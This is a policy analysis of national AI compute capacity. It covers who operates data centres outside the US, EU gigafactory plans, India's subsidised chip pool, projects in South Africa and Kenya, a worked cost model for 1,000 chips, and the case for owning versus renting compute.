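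In *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?*, Richardson, Yi and colleagues (2026) looked beyond the big cloud providers. They searched for data centre projects in 193 countries and found 775 in 123 countries outside the United States, with existing and planned investment totalling $360 billion. They recorded where each operator had its headquarters. They used investment as a stand-in for compute because few projects disclose their chips.

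| Operator's home | Share of projects | Share of investment | Share of investment in AI projects |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 18% | 48% | 56% |
| China | 8% | 5% | 0% |
| Host country | 10% | 11% | 19% |
| Not identified | 53% | 36% | 25% |

American companies run relatively few projects, but they tend to be expensive. Excluding unidentified operators raises the American share of investment to 75%. That figure is probably too high, because the press is less likely to mention a small local operator than Microsoft.

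The data end in the third quarter of 2024 and include projects that companies had only announced. Richardson and colleagues began by asking an AI search tool about "sovereign compute" in each country, which may have turned up more government-backed projects than a plain search for data centres would have. Their figures for China are almost certainly too low.

American companies were the only identified operators, by investment, in 26 countries, and Chinese companies were the only ones in eight, including Ghana, Senegal and Zambia. American officials can use the American operators to regulate chips that have already left the United States. Host governments, however, may gain little control over a data centre by subsidising it.

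### The European Union: gigafactories and grid queues

Most of the EU's public AI computers are supercomputers that scientists share with companies. JUPITER, in Germany, has about 24,000 Nvidia chips and was among the world's ten most powerful systems in November 2026, according to EuroHPC JU's *EuroHPC supercomputers confirm Europe's strong position in global rankings* (2026). A second machine of that class, Alice Recoque, is due in France in 2027. The EU also funds 19 "AI factories", smaller centres attached to its supercomputers. One planned in Santiago de Compostela, Spain, has a budget of $97 million and will specialise in health.

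The European Commission now wants far larger sites. On 30 July 2026 it opened bidding for up to seven "gigafactories" with at least 100,000 advanced chips each, according to Stan's *Europe opens bidding for seven AI ‘gigafactories’ in a €30bn bid* (2026). Each would be about four times as powerful as the largest data centre in the EU today. Telecompaper's *EU opens tender for EUR 10 bln in funding for AI gigafactories* reports that the Commission raised the number of sites to seven after strong interest from bidders. The Commission hopes to have them running by mid-2028, according to Euronews' *EU opens call for seven 'gigafactories' to train AI technologies* (2026).

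Stan also reports that the seven sites together would more than double the EU's AI compute, so the compute they would add is a rough ceiling on what the EU has now. If their 700,000 chips were Nvidia Blackwells, that ceiling would be about 1.6 million H100-equivalents. The world's stock in mid-2026 was probably around 35 million, which would put the EU's share below 5%, although the EU produces more than a sixth of the world's GDP. The ceiling would be higher if the Commission had more powerful chips in mind.

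The gigafactory plan calls for €10 billion from the EU and its member states and €20 billion from private investors, but only about €1 billion was firmly committed in July. Thirty billion euros for 700,000 chips is about €43,000 a chip, roughly the price of a Blackwell chip, so very little would remain for buildings and power equipment. The gigafactories will therefore either cost more than planned or be smaller.

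American technology companies will spend about $670 billion on computing in 2026, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026). At that rate, they match the entire gigafactory budget in less than three weeks. If worldwide chip sales keep growing 2.5-fold a year, the world would have more than 130 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2027, and 1.6 million would be little more than 1% of them. Newer chips would raise that figure, but the gigafactories would at best stop the EU from falling further behind.

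Private investors will also ask who will rent the chips. The Commission wants the sites to be used for training frontier models, but few European companies train them. Ordinary businesses mostly want to run finished models, which they can already do on an American cloud. Public money lowers the investors' risk, but a gigafactory with half its chips unrented would still lose money as the chips aged.

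Even a funded project has to find 200 to 300 megawatts of power for each site. The think tank Ember estimated in 2025 that new data centres in Europe's main hubs (Frankfurt, London, Amsterdam, Paris and Dublin) waited seven to ten years on average for a grid connection. That is about twice as long as a leading chip stays in use for frontier training, so a developer joining the queue can't know what hardware the site will hold. Data centres already use more than a fifth of Ireland's electricity, and new ones there must have their own generators or batteries.

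Builders can go where power is easier to get. Most of Europe's AI compute is in the Nordic countries, according to Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, which is based on public announcements of sites of at least 10 megawatts. It puts Europe's total at about 2 gigawatts by the end of 2026 and almost 21 gigawatts by 2031, when France would have 37%. The 2031 figure assumes that companies will build most of what they have announced, which seems optimistic given the queues.

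The gigafactories won't end the EU's reliance on American technology, because their chips will be American too. American companies also lead the European cloud market, where Synergy Research Group found in 2025 that Amazon, Microsoft and Google held about 70% and European providers about 15%. The EU has responded with the Cloud and AI Development Act, which has four tiers of requirements for European ownership and location. The Act is meant to keep non-EU providers from running cloud infrastructure for sensitive work, according to Tech Policy Press' *Which AI Sovereignty Are You Buying*.

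### India's pool of subsidised chips

India's government has taken a cheaper approach. It pays part of the rent on private Indian companies' chips instead of building its own data centres. The programme is part of the IndiaAI Mission, which the cabinet approved in March 2024 with a budget of ₹103.7 billion (about $1.2 billion) over five years. About 44% of that is for compute.

In India, data centre companies such as Yotta and E2E Networks bid to supply chips at a fixed hourly price. Start-ups, universities, students and public bodies apply to use them, and the government covers up to 40% of the cost for approved projects. By late 2025 the scheme had about 38,000 chips, many of them H100s, at an average subsidised price of ₹65 (about 75 US cents) an hour. In February 2026 the technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, promised another 20,000.

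The Indian price of 75 cents is about a quarter of the $2.74 that one international index showed for renting an H100 in October 2026. The comparison somewhat overstates the Indian discount, because the Indian pool includes weaker chips and rents rose during 2026. Still, far more people will want chips at that price than can have them, so officials have to decide which projects deserve them.

The best-known recipient is Sarvam AI, a Bangalore start-up that got 4,096 H100s for six months to train models for Indian languages. Running at 40% of peak speed, those chips could in that time do about 2.6 × 10^25 operations, roughly a quarter of what the largest Claude models of 2026 used. In February 2026 Sarvam presented a model with 105 billion parameters. The scheme can give one company enough compute to train a serious national model, but a few such awards would use up most of the pool.

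xAI's Colossus data centre had about 200,000 Nvidia chips in 2025, more than five times as many as India's whole public pool. It has since lost its lead: Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* identifies its successor, Colossus 2, as the largest AI data centre in the world. The chips in Colossus can also work on one training run, whereas several companies own the Indian chips and keep them in different places. India has about one subsidised chip for every 38,000 people.

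The pool is only part of India's compute. In late 2025, Google promised $15 billion over five years for a data centre hub in Visakhapatnam, and Microsoft promised $17.5 billion over four years. Each sum is more than ten times the budget of the IndiaAI Mission. American companies are therefore likely to own most of India's new compute, and the government does not set their prices.

Export rules do not limit India's supply of chips. Its 38,000 chips would have fitted even within the AI Diffusion Rule's cap of 50,000 H100s. The government could attract more chips with a larger subsidy, provided that suppliers could get them.

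### South Africa and Kenya

Africa has less than 1% of the world's data centre capacity, according to *Mapping the Artificial Intelligence Divide in Africa* (2026). South Africa has 64 data centres, Nigeria 28 and Kenya 19, and few are equipped for AI. African researchers who need GPUs have mostly had to rent them in Europe or the United States.

The largest African plan for AI chips comes from Cassava Technologies, a company founded by the Zimbabwean businessman Strive Masiyiwa. In March 2025 it announced plans for a data centre in South Africa with 3,000 Nvidia chips, followed by sites in Egypt, Kenya, Morocco and Nigeria. It aimed to install about 12,000 chips over three to four years at a cost of up to $720 million, or $60,000 a chip including the facilities. If each chip matched an H100, all 12,000 would have been about 0.06% of the world's stock at the end of 2025.

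Cassava sells computing time, so universities can use its chips only if they can pay. A local supplier helps researchers whose data must stay in the country, and it can bill them in local currency. But prices in rand or naira still have to cover the cost of hardware that Cassava bought in dollars.

The University of Cape Town is building a much smaller system for researchers. Its African Compute Initiative has an infrastructure grant of 71 million rand ($4.2 million), according to CNAS's *The Rise of Sovereign AI*, an index of government-backed AI projects last updated in August 2026. The initiative aims to serve about 100 users in its first year and 300 at five or more institutions by its third. The university has not published the number of chips, but the whole grant would buy 84 at $50,000 each, including servers and networking. That would be enough to adapt open-weight models to African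 languages or run experiments on small models, though a single large training run could occupy the system for months.

The site will have solar panels with a peak output of 180 kilowatts, which would cover only part of the power even 84 chips need, and only in daylight. South Africa's grid has improved since 2023, when the national utility cut power to some customers on most days of the year, but anyone planning to run chips around the clock will still take those outages into account.

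Kenya is limited by the size of its grid. In May 2024 Microsoft and Abu Dhabi's G42 announced a $1 billion investment in Kenya that included a data centre at the Olkaria geothermal field. The first phase was to have 100 megawatts, and the companies spoke of eventually expanding to a gigawatt. Kenya's peak demand is roughly 2.4 gigawatts, so the first phase would equal about 4% of it and a gigawatt more than 40%. Olkaria's steam is clean and reliable, but the government would have to add a lot of generating capacity before it could offer a gigawatt to one customer.

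A large foreign-owned site could help pay for new power stations, which Kenya may want anyway. It would do less for Kenyan researchers unless the contract reserved some of the chips for them.

### What 1,000 chips cost

Suppose a government wants 1,000 of Nvidia's B300 chips for a national research centre and expects to use them for four years. The table is based on a price of $40,000 a chip, 3 megawatts of capacity (from the roughly 3,100 watts per GPU that Humain is planning for in Saudi Arabia), building costs of $10 million a megawatt, and electricity at 10 cents a kilowatt-hour. The government borrows the money for the hardware and building and repays it in four equal annual instalments.

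| Cost over four years ($ million) | Interest rate of 4% | Interest rate of 12% |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | 40 | 40 |
| Servers, networking and storage | 10 | 10 |
| Building, cooling and power equipment | 30 | 30 |
| Electricity | 11 | 11 |
| Staff and repairs | 10 | 10 |
| Interest | 8 | 25 |
| **Total** | **109** | **126** |

The chips account for only about a third of the total. The poorer borrower pays $17 million more in interest, which is more than either borrower's entire electricity bill. Cheap power therefore helps a country with expensive credit less than it seems to. The building would outlast the chips, so installing a second generation of chips would cost less than the original project.

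At the higher interest rate, the centre costs about $31 million a year. That is about 6% of the annual budget of South Africa's science department, which is roughly 9 billion rand, or $530 million. The department could afford this, but it would have to cut something else. A country with a GDP of $20 billion that spends 0.3% of it on research has $60 million a year for all its laboratories, salaries and field stations, and the centre would take about half of that.

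For that money, the centre could have enough computing power to train a large AI model. CNAS reports that SK Telecom, a South Korean company, pre-trained a model with 519 billion parameters in about 73 days, using between 1,024 and 1,536 of Nvidia's H200 chips. One thousand B300s have more computing power than those H200s and could do the same work in about seven weeks. But SK Telecom also had engineers who knew how to train such a model, and the $10 million for staff and repairs would not pay for many engineers with that skill.

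If the chips were always in use, each hour would cost $3.10 at the low interest rate and $3.59 at the high one. Renting a B200, a slightly older chip, cost $8.92 an hour on demand in early December 2026. At that price, buying is cheaper if the chips are busy at least 35% to 40% of the time. If rents halved, the chips would have to be busy 70% to 80% of the time, which a new centre with a few hundred researchers might never reach. Power cuts also raise costs. At the higher interest rate, a site without power a fifth of the time would pay about $4.40 for each usable hour.

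### Owning chips or depending on someone else's

Governments and businesses can do most of what they want with AI without owning chips. A health ministry that wants to summarise patient records can pay a developer to use its model or rent a few GPUs, and it can start next week. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, argues that for countries behind the technological frontier, adopting AI quickly can matter more than controlling it. A ministry that spends three years and $126 million on a data centre may end up with old, unused chips.

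Renting also leaves the provider with the risk that the chips become obsolete, which matters most to a government that cannot predict its needs. Many countries have few people who can run a large cluster, and owning one does not make a country more independent if the cluster sits idle.

The case for owning is that a foreign company or government could cut the country off. In July 2025 Microsoft suspended email and other cloud services to Nayara Energy, an Indian refiner partly owned by Russia's Rosneft, after the EU imposed sanctions on it. India had not joined those sanctions. Microsoft restored the services within days, after Nayara took it to court in Delhi. That year the Associated Press also reported that the chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court had lost access to his Microsoft email after the United States imposed sanctions on him. Microsoft says it never suspended its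 services to the court.

Neither case involved AI chips, and both concerned particular targets of sanctions. The United States has never cut a friendly country off from cloud computing altogether, and doing so would ruin a very profitable business for American companies. But a state may worry about a complete cut-off even if it doesn't expect one, because the threat alone could weaken its position in a trade dispute. The more its hospitals and tax offices depend on AI, the more it would concede to keep the service running.

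Buying chips reduces a country's dependence on foreign companies but doesn't end it. CNAS tracks 185 "sovereign AI" projects, in which governments put money into national computing, models or data. Nvidia supplies the GPUs for 45% of the infrastructure projects. More than three fifths of all projects disclose a foreign partner, and four fifths of those involve an American company. Owning chips still helps, because a country that loses its supplier has years rather than hours to find a replacement.

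Some commercial offers give a country much less than that. Nvidia, Microsoft, Google, Amazon and OpenAI all sell "sovereign" products, such as a local cloud region or a model that runs inside the country. Stanford HAI's *The Commercial Landscape of AI Sovereignty Offerings* concludes that these can increase domestic control but often rearrange a country's dependence. A buyer's control depends partly on who can switch the system off, and an American company operating it from Seattle could do so even if the data stayed in Frankfurt.

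Portulans Institute's *Programmable Sovereignty* proposes that a country own a small amount of shared compute, just enough to make its dependence reversible. That seems more sensible than trying to match American clusters or owning nothing. The 1,000 B300s in the example have enough memory to hold about 250 copies of Llama 3.1 405B. During a dispute, they could run a decent open-weight model for a country's hospitals, courts and emergency services, though other users would have to wait or go without. The country could rent the rest of its compute, preferably from providers in more than one jurisdiction.

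The poorest countries could not afford even 1,000 chips alone. Four neighbours could share the cost at about $8 million a year each, but three of them would depend on chips located in the fourth. They would need a treaty that guaranteed each country its share of computing time and barred the host from taking it all in an emergency.
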